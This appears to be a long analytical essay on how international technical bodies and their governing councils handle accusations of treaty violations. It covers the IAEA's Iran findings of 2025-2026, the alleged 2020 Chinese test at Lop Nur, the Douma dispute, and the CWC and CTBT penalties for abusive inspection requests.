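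The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. Nineteen members voted for it, 11 abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran called the resolution political and said it would open another enrichment site "in a secure location".

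Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards. Alvira mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used the finding to justify war. There is much less reason to think that the finding caused the attack. UN News' *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* reported on the day of the vote that rumours of an Israeli attack were already circulating. The day before, the US State Department had announced that it was withdrawing non-essential staff from the region, and President Trump had earlier said that Israel or the United States might strike if the talks failed. Israel could hardly have planned such a campaign overnight, though it may have chosen the date because of the vote.

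The finding did not restrain anyone either. Oman had announced another round of US–Iranian talks for that Sunday, so the attack disrupted the diplomacy that the Board had just endorsed. It also disrupted inspections. Iran had recently declared a new enrichment plant at Esfahan, and Davenport (2025) notes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the agency was due to visit it on 13 June, the day the strikes began. Israel could cite the Board's finding even though it had no seat on the Board and could not have voted for it.

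### The second war and the report to the council

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a law its parliament had passed. It cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors could return to the bombed sites, but by mid-November the agency reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, by 19 votes to three with 12 abstentions, urging Iran to comply fully. Iran responded by formally ending the Cairo agreement.

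On 28 February 2026 a second and much longer war with the United States and Israel began, and more nuclear facilities came under attack. On 10 June the Board adopted another resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions. The Board recalled its finding from the year before and did not make a new one, but it added a new complaint that for a year Iran had not given inspectors the access they needed to verify its declared uranium.

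The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it was in arrears. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, points out that two disputes lay behind the vote. The original finding concerned the old uranium traces and predated the wars. The newer dispute was about the bombed sites and a stockpile that the agency had put at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

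Speaking for the four sponsors, the American ambassador to the agency said that "safeguards obligations are not optional" and that the report would show a common will to hold Iran to account. The sponsors argue that the agency cannot give assurances about material it has not seen, and that Iran had refused for more than a year to show it that material. The British ambassador had argued the previous November that the Board was asking only for what Iran already owed. The sponsors can also cite Article XII.C, which requires a report once the Board has found non-compliance.

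Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool" and said that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". A foreign ministry spokesman said Iran had committed no non-compliance, and that what others called non-compliance resulted from the attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the attackers of disrupting verification and then using "that very disruption as a pretext" for the resolution. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the report "lacks a legal basis" and politicised a technical matter.

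The Security Council has since done little. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a plan to extend the mandate of a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran. The council's members disagree about whether those sanctions are in force, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) explains. Britain, France and Germany triggered their return in August 2025 under the 2015 nuclear deal, but Russia and China consider that step invalid.

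On 27 October the council took up Iran's nuclear file. Russia and China voted against the agenda, but vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. The agenda passed by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the council that the agency still could not rule out diversion. But he said remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

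The agency has since softened its approach slightly. Its report of 13 November called the situation that the attacks had created "unprecedented" and proposed gradual steps to let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Najafi still objected. On 19 November, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported his argument that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring would mean blaming the victim and not the aggressor.

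### Unfounded, or founded and misused

When an accused state calls a finding a pretext, it may mean that the facts do not support the finding, or that other states are using the finding, sound or not, to justify what they already wanted to do. Iran makes both complaints, and the second is stronger.

The June 2025 finding looks well founded, at least for what it claims. Inspectors found uranium at undeclared sites, and the agency judged Iran's answers inadequate over several years. The Board listed Iran's failures before the attacks began, so the attacks cannot explain them. The objection about legal basis is also weak, because Article XII.C requires the report. But the long delay does suggest that the sponsors treated this duty as a bargaining tool. One senior Western diplomat told reporters in June 2025 that a referral would probably follow that summer if Iran did not cooperate.

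Iran's argument is stronger against the complaints that the Board added in 2026. Inspectors cannot safely visit a site during an air campaign, and a full account of where the enriched uranium is could help an attacker find it. Article 19 also creates an awkward incentive, because a state that bombs a nuclear plant can prevent the agency from verifying what is inside, then vote to report the agency's inability to verify to the Security Council. The United States joined the bombing and sponsored the resolutions that followed.

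But the attacks do not excuse all of Iran's conduct. In October Grossi told the council that Iran was also withholding information and access for facilities unaffected by the attacks, except the Bushehr power reactor. Najafi's statement that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" is also hard to reconcile with the June 2025 law under which it suspended cooperation.

The sponsors had purposes beyond verification. Any member of the 2015 deal could bring back UN sanctions by complaining, but this right was due to expire in October 2025, so Britain, France and Germany had a reason to want a finding by the summer. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), said some saw the later report to the Security Council as a way to add legal pressure to economic strangulation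 and a naval blockade. He thought it "an exercise in futility" because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

Using a finding to seek sanctions is not an abuse in itself, since findings go to the Security Council under the Statute so that it can respond. Using one to justify a war the council has not authorised is different. Israel's preparations suggest that it would have attacked without the finding, which would make any appeal to the finding a pretext even if the resolution was entirely accurate.

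Better evidence or a stricter vote can reduce the risk of an unfounded finding, but misuse of a finding begins after the vote, when the Board has little control over it. The Board could at least state what it has not found, to make it harder to present missing records from twenty years ago as proof of a bomb programme today. The 2025 resolution contained no such statement, and its clear endorsement of negotiations did not prevent an attack within a day.

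### Whether members judge alike

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. Israel had made no public accusation, and it did not acknowledge the strike until 2018. Syria cleared the ruins and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit in 2008, but refused to let them return. The inspectors found uranium particles that Syria could not explain convincingly, and in May 2011 the agency's Director General concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the agency's Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in a single resolution, by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and the council took no action. The finding came nearly four years after the attack, too late for anyone to have used it to justify the strike.

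Critics of the Board point to two countries that it treated more leniently. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a small amount of plutonium in the 1980s. The Director General called this a matter of serious concern. Early in 2005 he reported that Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. The Board did not find either country non-compliant. Both were close partners of the United States. Article XII.C makes no exception for small quantities or friendly governments.

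The Board's defenders can answer that the quantities were tiny and that both governments helped the inspectors clear the matter up. This distinction is reasonable, because the 2025 finding against Iran concerned its failure to cooperate. The Board had also been patient with Iran, waiting almost two years after the damning report of 2003. Even so, a body that can decide case by case what counts as non-compliance can spare its friends without explaining why. Leniency towards South Korea does not show that the finding against Iran was wrong, but it makes the accusation of bias harder to dismiss.

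The voting record also suggests that alliances may play a part. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 but opposed every resolution against it in 2025 and 2026. The attacks might explain their later votes, but not their vote against the June 2025 finding, which took place the day before the attacks began. On the other side, the same four governments sponsored both the finding and the report.

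Governments outside these two camps are the best test of independent judgment, and the signs are mixed. Support rose from 21 votes to 23 between June and September 2026. The Board's membership changes at the agency's annual conference, normally later in September, so at least two governments probably changed their vote. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence or the sponsors' lobbying moved them, because the Board votes in closed session.

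Treating the members as independent judges is also problematic because most have no inspectors of their own and depend on the same report from the Director General. If the report is wrong, many of them will be wrong together, even if they vote honestly. Adding more governments to the Board would do little to correct such an error.

### What a higher bar would have changed

The IAEA's voting rule can make support for a finding look broader than it is. The vote of June 2025 was 19 to three, or 86 per cent of the votes cast, but those 19 members were only 54 per cent of the 35-member Board. The CTBT's threshold of 30 votes out of 51, about 59 per cent, would require 21 votes on a Board of that size.

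| Date | What the Board decided | For–against–abstaining | Share of votes cast | Share of all 35 members | Would it reach 21 votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran in non-compliance | 22–1–12 | 96% | 63% | Yes |
| February 2006 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | 90% | 77% | Yes |
| June 2011 | Syria in non-compliance, and report it | 17–6–11 | 74% | 49% | No |
| June 2025 | Iran in non-compliance | 19–3–11 | 86% | 54% | No |
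| September 2026 | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | 88% | 66% | Yes |

On these numbers, the 2025 finding would have failed by two votes, while the 2026 report, which depended on that finding, would have passed. But governments vote with the rule in mind. Under the present rule, abstaining is an easy way to avoid offending anyone, and some of the 11 abstainers in June 2025 may have been content to see the resolution pass without them. If abstaining had meant defeating it, a few might have voted in favour. The sponsors might also have lobbied harder, softened the text or waited for another meeting.

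A higher voting threshold can also block well-founded findings, and Syria is the clearest example. The evidence of a reactor was strong and Syria had obstructed the inspectors for three years, yet fewer than half of the Board's members voted for the finding. If the rule had required 21 votes, the finding would have failed unless four more governments had supported it. In June 2025 the same rule might have denied Israel a new finding against Iran to cite, but Israel had earlier attacked Syria without such a finding.

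## Independent technical bodies that test the claim

Most governments on the IAEA's Board rely on the agency's experts, so the Board's judgment of an accusation depends heavily on how well those experts can test it. They can do so if they have evidence that did not come from the accuser. Sometimes they can also test the accuser's own evidence, as IAEA staff did before the Iraq war when they recognised that documents about uranium from Niger were forged.

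The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has a great deal of its own evidence, even though the treaty is not in force. Its network monitors the ground, oceans and atmosphere for explosions and tests the air for radioactive traces. In February 2026 it had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO 2026). The sensors run all the time, so a record of any given day exists before anyone makes an accusation about it. But the stations are on national territory, and governments can withhold the data. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that the US State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors in China.

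The organisation's methods are public, and *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the routine. Software at each station compares the average shaking over a short window with the average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set value. Grouping sensors into an array cancels much of the background noise, so in theory an array of 16 sensors can detect a signal a quarter as strong as a single sensor needs. Other software then searches for a place and time that would explain the signals at several stations, and analysts review the results before they publish a bulletin. An outsider who doubts the bulletin can reprocess the data.

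OPCW inspectors seal each sample of soil, blood or metal, record everyone who handles it, and send it to at least two independent laboratories. Without this record, called the chain of custody, the accused can say that somebody swapped or contaminated the sample.

Both the CWC and the CTBT forbid the secretariat's staff to take instructions from any government, and both usually leave the verdict to states. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, notes that CTBT member states make the final judgment on whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, and that the treaty does not ask the staff to calculate a yield. This spares the experts from having to accuse a powerful government of lying, but it also lets every government interpret their report in its own way.

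### The American accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or exploding a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the explosion. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the CTBT. Both countries have signed the treaty but not ratified it, so their only obligation is to avoid acting against its purpose.

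Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, answered the same day. He said the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that on 22 June 2020 it had not detected any event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". Later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave more detail at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT at Lop Nur, China's test site, about 720 kilometres away. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything but "a singular explosion", and ruled out an earthquake or mining. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* identifies the station as PS23, part of the CTBTO's own network. The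 public part of the American case therefore relied on data that the CTBTO already had.

Floyd then issued a second statement, which reported two very small seismic events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only on the day that Yeaw spoke, and suggests that the organisation and the US government may have been in contact. A simpler possibility is that Floyd was answering reporters who wanted to know about the minute Yeaw had just named. The two statements can both be true if the organisation calls an event "consistent" with a nuclear test only when it is large enough to show the marks of one. Even so, few readers of the first statement would have guessed that the network had recorded anything.

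The locations also fit the American account poorly. Floyd's coordinates put the two events nearly 60 kilometres apart, whereas Yeaw spoke of one explosion. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that both points are more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site. But signals this weak give only a rough position, so the coordinates are not enough to clear China either.

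NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that watches for nuclear tests, independently detected the 09:18 signal. The compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong compared with the shear waves, which move it from side to side. An explosion tends to produce this pattern because it pushes outwards in all directions. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce it too, particularly when the data come from only one high-quality station. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that he would not call the evidence strong or conclusive (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

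Satellite images were inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They add that China could have tested in another part of the site, or in one of these tunnels without leaving anything visible from above.

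Kitov reanalyzed the seismic data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which searches for weaker signals with the same shape as the recording of a known event. This can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. In the region around Lop Nur he found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin lists one. Two thirds of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work. The software flagged these events automatically and analysts would still have to confirm them, so they are not evidence of a nuclear test, but they do show that the region has many small disturbances among which a weak explosion could go unnoticed.

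Seismologists can be much more definite when they have better signals. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* examines an event about 25 kilometres from the test site's tunnels, close enough to arouse suspicion. Good recordings from central Asia and Alaska showed that its source was 20 to 25 kilometres underground, far deeper than anyone could place a bomb, and that rock had slipped along a fault, so the event was plainly natural. The 2020 signals were too weak for the same analysis.

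### What the network can and cannot measure

The 500-tonne figure is better understood as the size from which the organisation expects to identify an explosion as a possible nuclear test than as a detection limit, since the network recorded the two smaller events in 2020. Seismologists can detect much smaller explosions where they have recordings of earlier ones to use as templates. Liang cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, who wrote in 2020 that the network might detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

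Decoupling makes a nuclear test look smaller to distant seismometers. The US National Academy of Sciences reported in 2012 that the most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, had reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70. It expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock, where a 300-tonne test would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes.

| Real yield (tonnes) | Apparent yield in rock, factor 20 | Apparent yield in rock, factor 40 | Apparent yield in salt, factor 70 |
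|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 15 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 250 | 143 |

In theory, even a 10,000-tonne test, two thirds the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could stay at or below the 500-tonne level. The main difficulty would be digging the cavity. Kitov estimates that a 1,000-tonne test needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, a 300-tonne test would need a radius of about 13 metres and a 10,000-tonne test about 43 metres. The cavity should also be spherical, because long, tunnel-shaped cavities reduced the signal from chemical explosions by a factor of only 5 to 10. Gas from the vaporised rock may also seep out through cracks and reveal the test, though thick salt would largely prevent this.

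The factor therefore depends on the geology, and the sources differ on the geology of Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez say the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang says China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. If the 2020 event was an explosion in one of the tunnels, the factors for rock probably apply.

NORSAR put the apparent size of the 2020 event at 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. If it was a decoupled test, the real yield was 20 to 40 times larger, or 60 to 600 tonnes. If it was an ordinary explosion, it was no bigger than a large quarry blast, and if it was an earthquake, there was no yield. Yeaw would not say how large he thought the test was.

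An accusation of decoupling is very hard to refute with seismometers. A strong signal would support it, a weak one fits it, and the accuser could attribute the absence of a signal to successful muffling. Radioactive particles or gases would be much better evidence, but nobody has announced finding any. If the treaty were in force and its council approved an inspection, inspectors could look for traces at the site, although much of the short-lived material would have decayed after almost six years.

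Rusten and Liang both say the CTBT's negotiators agreed that it bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that the treaty contains no agreed definition, and that the line between permitted and forbidden experiments is technically hard to draw. Even an excellent seismic record could not show which side of that line a borderline experiment fell on.

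### How each side read the silence

On 11 February Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, said Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The statement demonstrated much less than that, because DiNanno had accused China of muffling its tests so that the network would miss them, and Floyd had said in the same statement that the network was rated for explosions of 500 tonnes and upwards. The second statement was more useful because it said outright that the cause was unknown, and if the organisation had said this on 6 February, Li would have had less to quote in China's defence.

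Li also called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume nuclear testing. Some evidence supports this. At the end of October 2025 President Trump had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned the order immediately before he accused China. If China were testing secretly, "equal basis" could be read to justify US nuclear explosions. But the US energy secretary said within days of the order that it did not cover nuclear explosions, and the State Department had voiced concern about Lop Nur since 2019, during Trump's first term. Osugi considers the link between the accusation and any return to testing unclear.

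The accusation was not frivolous, since a real signal came from roughly the right region with a pattern that an explosion could produce. But the public evidence does not support Yeaw's near-certainty. He may have had other grounds for it, but he declined to answer when a reporter asked whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

The United States' later actions fit an honest suspicion, and perhaps also a wish for leverage. In September 2026, American officials were pressing China in confidential talks about low-yield tests at Lop Nur and proposing radiation and seismic sensors, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving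 ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). On 6 October Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race*, reported that the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. A government that wanted only an excuse to test would have little reason to offer visits to its own sites. But the United States also wants China to join a new arms control treaty, and the accusation puts pressure on China to negotiate.

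Sensors at the test site could show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which distant sensors cannot do. Rusten proposes using standard neutron-measuring equipment for this, with independent scientists or the CTBTO helping to run it. If only American officials read the sensors at Lop Nur, other countries would again have to take the accuser's word. The simplest way to give the CTBTO itself access would be to bring the treaty into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. In October 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution calling for the treaty to enter into force.

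### The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no such body

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, no monitoring network and only a handful of permanent staff, who organise meetings and collect declarations.

In March 2022, two weeks after it invaded Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had for years paid for safer storage and better diagnostic equipment at the laboratories, under a programme that grew out of the clean-up of Soviet weapons. Russia published documents that it said proved a weapons programme. Outside biologists, including some Russians, examined the documents and saw ordinary public-health research. UN disarmament officials told the Security Council that they knew of no such programme and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

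Russia then invoked Article V of the convention, which lets a party call a consultative meeting. The parties met in Geneva in August and September 2022, only the second such meeting in the treaty's history. Russia asked its questions, and Ukraine and the United States answered them at length. In their final report, the parties recorded only that they had reached no consensus on whether the answers were sufficient.

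Article VI lets a party complain to the Security Council, and in October Russia became the first state to do so. Russia proposed that the council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

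On the public evidence, the claim of a weapons programme looks frivolous, and the ten abstentions suggest that it persuaded few governments. But no neutral expert had visited the laboratories, so Russia could keep saying that its questions were unanswered. A commission of 15 governments would not have helped much, since Russia and the United States would both have sat on it. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but Russia's main complaint was about their development. Without a technical body, even an innocent state has trouble clearing itself. Ukraine and the United States could deny the charge and hand over documents, but they could not invite experts whose findings Russia had already agreed to accept.

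In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification among its subjects, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. As of 2026, the convention still has no verification mechanism. The parties are due to review it again by 2027. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

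### The dismissal of José Bustani

Rules that protect staff from government instructions do little if governments can dismiss the person in charge. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the OPCW. The member states unanimously re-elected him in 2000, a year early. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he resign, accusing him of mismanaging money and losing the confidence of members. He refused, and a motion against him in the Executive Council failed. The United States then called a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

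Bustani has said that the real reason for the campaign against him was Iraq. He was trying to persuade it to join the CWC, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was preparing its case for war. Bolton, who led the campaign, maintained that the issue was Bustani's management. The OPCW did have money problems, partly because member states paid late, and it had cut back its inspections. Both explanations could be true, but the timing makes it hard to believe that Iraq had nothing to do with it.

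In July 2003 an international tribunal that hears employment disputes ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. It reasoned that if governments could remove the head of such an organisation at will, its staff could not be independent. By then he had been replaced, and Iraq had been invaded four months earlier. The vote also shows that a removal can succeed without the support of most members. The treaty required two thirds of those present and voting, so the 43 abstentions did not count. The 48 states that voted to dismiss him cast 87 per cent of the votes but made up only about a third of the OPCW's members.

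### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 several dozen people died in Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town under government siege. Western governments accused Syria of a chemical attack. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on 14 April, a week before OPCW inspectors first reached the site, so the inspection came too late to restrain them.

In March 2019 the inspectors reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Their mandate did not let them say who. They had found two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed, and experts in three countries had concluded that the damage was consistent with a fall from a height.

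Leaked papers soon showed that some OPCW staff disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had worked at the site, had written that somebody had more probably placed the cylinders by hand, which would point to a staged attack. A second inspector complained that managers had removed doubts from an earlier draft, including toxicologists' opinion that the victims' symptoms did not match chlorine. Russia and Syria cited the leaks as proof that the West controlled the OPCW, and some Western academics and journalists demanded an explanation. Bustani sided with the critics. When Russia invited him to address the Security Council in October 2020, other members voted to stop him.

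An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW into the leaks found in February 2020 that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and that the second inspector had left before most of the analysis. A separate OPCW team reopened the case with a mandate to identify those responsible. In January 2023 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 identified people. The team drew on 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and it examined and rejected the theory that the attack was staged.

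The OPCW has the better case on what happened, because the later investigation had more evidence and directly tested the critics' alternative explanation. The critics' complaint about how the organisation treated dissent is stronger. An inquiry into who leaked a document cannot show whether the document was right, and the OPCW took almost four years after its first conclusion to publish its fullest answer. If it had published the engineer's objections alongside its reply in 2019, the leaks would have revealed much less.

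The mandate to assign blame is itself controversial. After Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW investigation in 2017, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organization's secretariat identify those who use chemical weapons in Syria. Russia argued that this turned a technical body into a prosecutor. Supporters answered that the veto had left nobody else to do the job. The change does make the staff a bigger target, since a government can more easily ignore a report that chlorine was present than one that names its air force.

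### Accusations in the Ukraine war

Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons since 2022. In May 2024 the United States said that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, as well as riot-control gases, which the CWC bans as a method of warfare. A few days later the OPCW said that the information from both sides was "insufficiently substantiated" and that no state had asked it to investigate. Unlike Floyd's first statement on China, this statement could hardly be read as clearing either side, because it described the evidence and did not suggest that nothing had happened.

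Ukraine later asked for technical help. Its own personnel had collected a grenade casing and soil from a trench after an incident on 20 September 2024. OPCW staff visited Ukraine, took custody of the samples, and checked the records of how Ukrainian personnel had handled them. Two laboratories found CS, a riot-control gas. The OPCW published the result in November 2024, and two further visits led to similar reports in 2025. In all three reports, the OPCW did not say who had used the gas or confirm the more serious charge about chloropicrin.

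Russia rejects these results and complains that the OPCW ignores its many accusations against Ukraine. The samples were first collected by one side in the war, and a custody record is weakest at the point where a soldier collects a sample. The OPCW's defenders can answer that it acted on a member's request about that member's own territory, as its rules allow. A similar request from Russia would be harder to grant if it concerned occupied land, because accepting Russia as the host could look like recognising its claim to the territory. The OPCW could apply the same rules to both governments and still test far more of one side's evidence than the other's.

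## Penalties and remedies against an accuser in bad faith

A government that makes an accusation in bad faith loses little if it can drop the matter and accuse again later, even when a technical body shows that the accusation is weak. The CWC and the CTBT both contain penalties meant to deter such abuse. Courts can also help an accused state without punishing anyone, by ruling that the state did nothing wrong.

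### What the two treaties allow

After a challenge inspection, the CWC's Executive Council reviews the inspectors' final report. Under paragraph 22 of Article IX, it must address any concerns about whether a breach occurred, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the council decides that more needs to be done, it must take "appropriate measures to redress the situation" under paragraph 23, which can include recommendations to the conference of all member states. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should pay any of the cost of the inspection, but it is not required to charge the accuser.

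The CTBT is more specific. Under paragraph 67 of Article IV, in the full text that Justice Canada publishes, the council must decide whether to penalise an accuser if it refuses an inspection because the request is "frivolous or abusive", or ends one early for the same reason. It may:

- charge the accuser for any preparations the technical secretariat has made;
- suspend the accuser's right to request inspections for a period;
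- suspend the accuser's right to serve on the council for a period.

Some online copies of the treaty leave out the first of these. The list is open-ended, so the council could choose another measure. An American analysis of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, explains that the paragraph is meant to discourage bad requests and that the council can impose the penalties without asking the conference of all the parties.

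If a CTBT inspection runs its full course, paragraph 65 requires the council to consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one, much as the CWC does. Paragraph 66 refers the council to the treaty's general article on sanctions, which sets no specific penalty for such abuse. The CTBT's clearest penalties therefore apply early in the process, while the CWC's apply at the end.

| What happens to the request | CWC | CTBT |
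|---|---|---|
| The council stops it at the outset as frivolous or abusive | Article IX names no penalty | Paragraph 67 penalties |
| The council ends the inspection early for that reason | Article IX has no such step | Paragraph 67 penalties |
| The inspection finishes and the council then finds abuse | The accuser may have to pay some of the cost | General measures, with no set penalty |

Neither treaty gives the accused state a right to compensation, even if it had to halt work and cover its equipment for days. The penalties apply only to inspection requests, so a government that makes its accusation in a speech, as the United States did about Lop Nur in February 2026, risks none of them.

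Neither clause has been used, because no CWC member is known to have requested a challenge inspection and the CTBT is not in force.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a calculating accuser only if its size, multiplied by the chance that the council will rule the request abusive, exceeds the accuser's expected gain. A $5 million penalty with a one-in-five chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $1 million, so it will not deter an accuser who expects to gain $2 million.

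The figures below are invented. The harasser wants to disrupt a rival's factory and has little evidence, so the council is fairly likely to recognize its bad faith. The honest accuser has a real but poorly documented suspicion, and runs a small risk that the council will mistake it for a harasser. It gains little because every other member shares the benefit of catching a violator. The third state wants grounds for a war and has carefully prepared its file.

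| Accuser (invented figures) | Gain from the request | Chance of a ruling of abuse | Expected cost of a $5 million bill | Expected cost of a $50 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harasser | $2 million | 50% | $2.5 million: deterred | $25 million: deterred |
| Honest accuser | $1 million | 10% | $0.5 million: goes ahead | $5 million: deterred |
| State seeking grounds for war | $10,000 million | 20% | $1 million: goes ahead | $10 million: goes ahead |

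The smaller bill deters the harasser but not the honest accuser. A bill ten times larger would silence the honest accuser and still not deter the state that wants a war. Deterring that state at these odds would take a bill of more than $50 billion, which it might refuse to pay. The bill would also arrive after the inspection and the council's review, by which time the war might have started.

Suspending the right to request inspections hurts an accuser only if it wants to make more requests, and the loss grows with the number it had planned. If a state using inspections as harassment had planned ten, each worth $2 million to it, suspension after the first would cost it $18 million. A state that needs only one inspection to build its case for war would lose nothing. Losing a council seat might matter more to a large state that expects to serve often, but hardly enough to change a decision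 about war.

A formal ruling of abuse could also damage the accuser's reputation, making other governments slower to believe its next accusation. This may well be the heaviest penalty for a government that needs allies. It is also the hardest to quantify, and a government that has already decided to act alone can discount it.

Heavier penalties can also lead a government to avoid the treaty's formal process and make its accusation in public instead. The accused would then face the same charge without an inspection that might clear it.

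### What economists found about frivolous lawsuits

Economists have studied the same problem in civil courts. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explains why people bring claims that both sides know would fail at trial. Filing a claim is cheap, but the defendant has to pay for a defence or lose by default. A defendant facing $100,000 in legal fees would be better off paying $50,000 to settle. An inspection request creates a similar imbalance, because the accuser writes a letter while the accused has to prepare a sensitive site for visitors.

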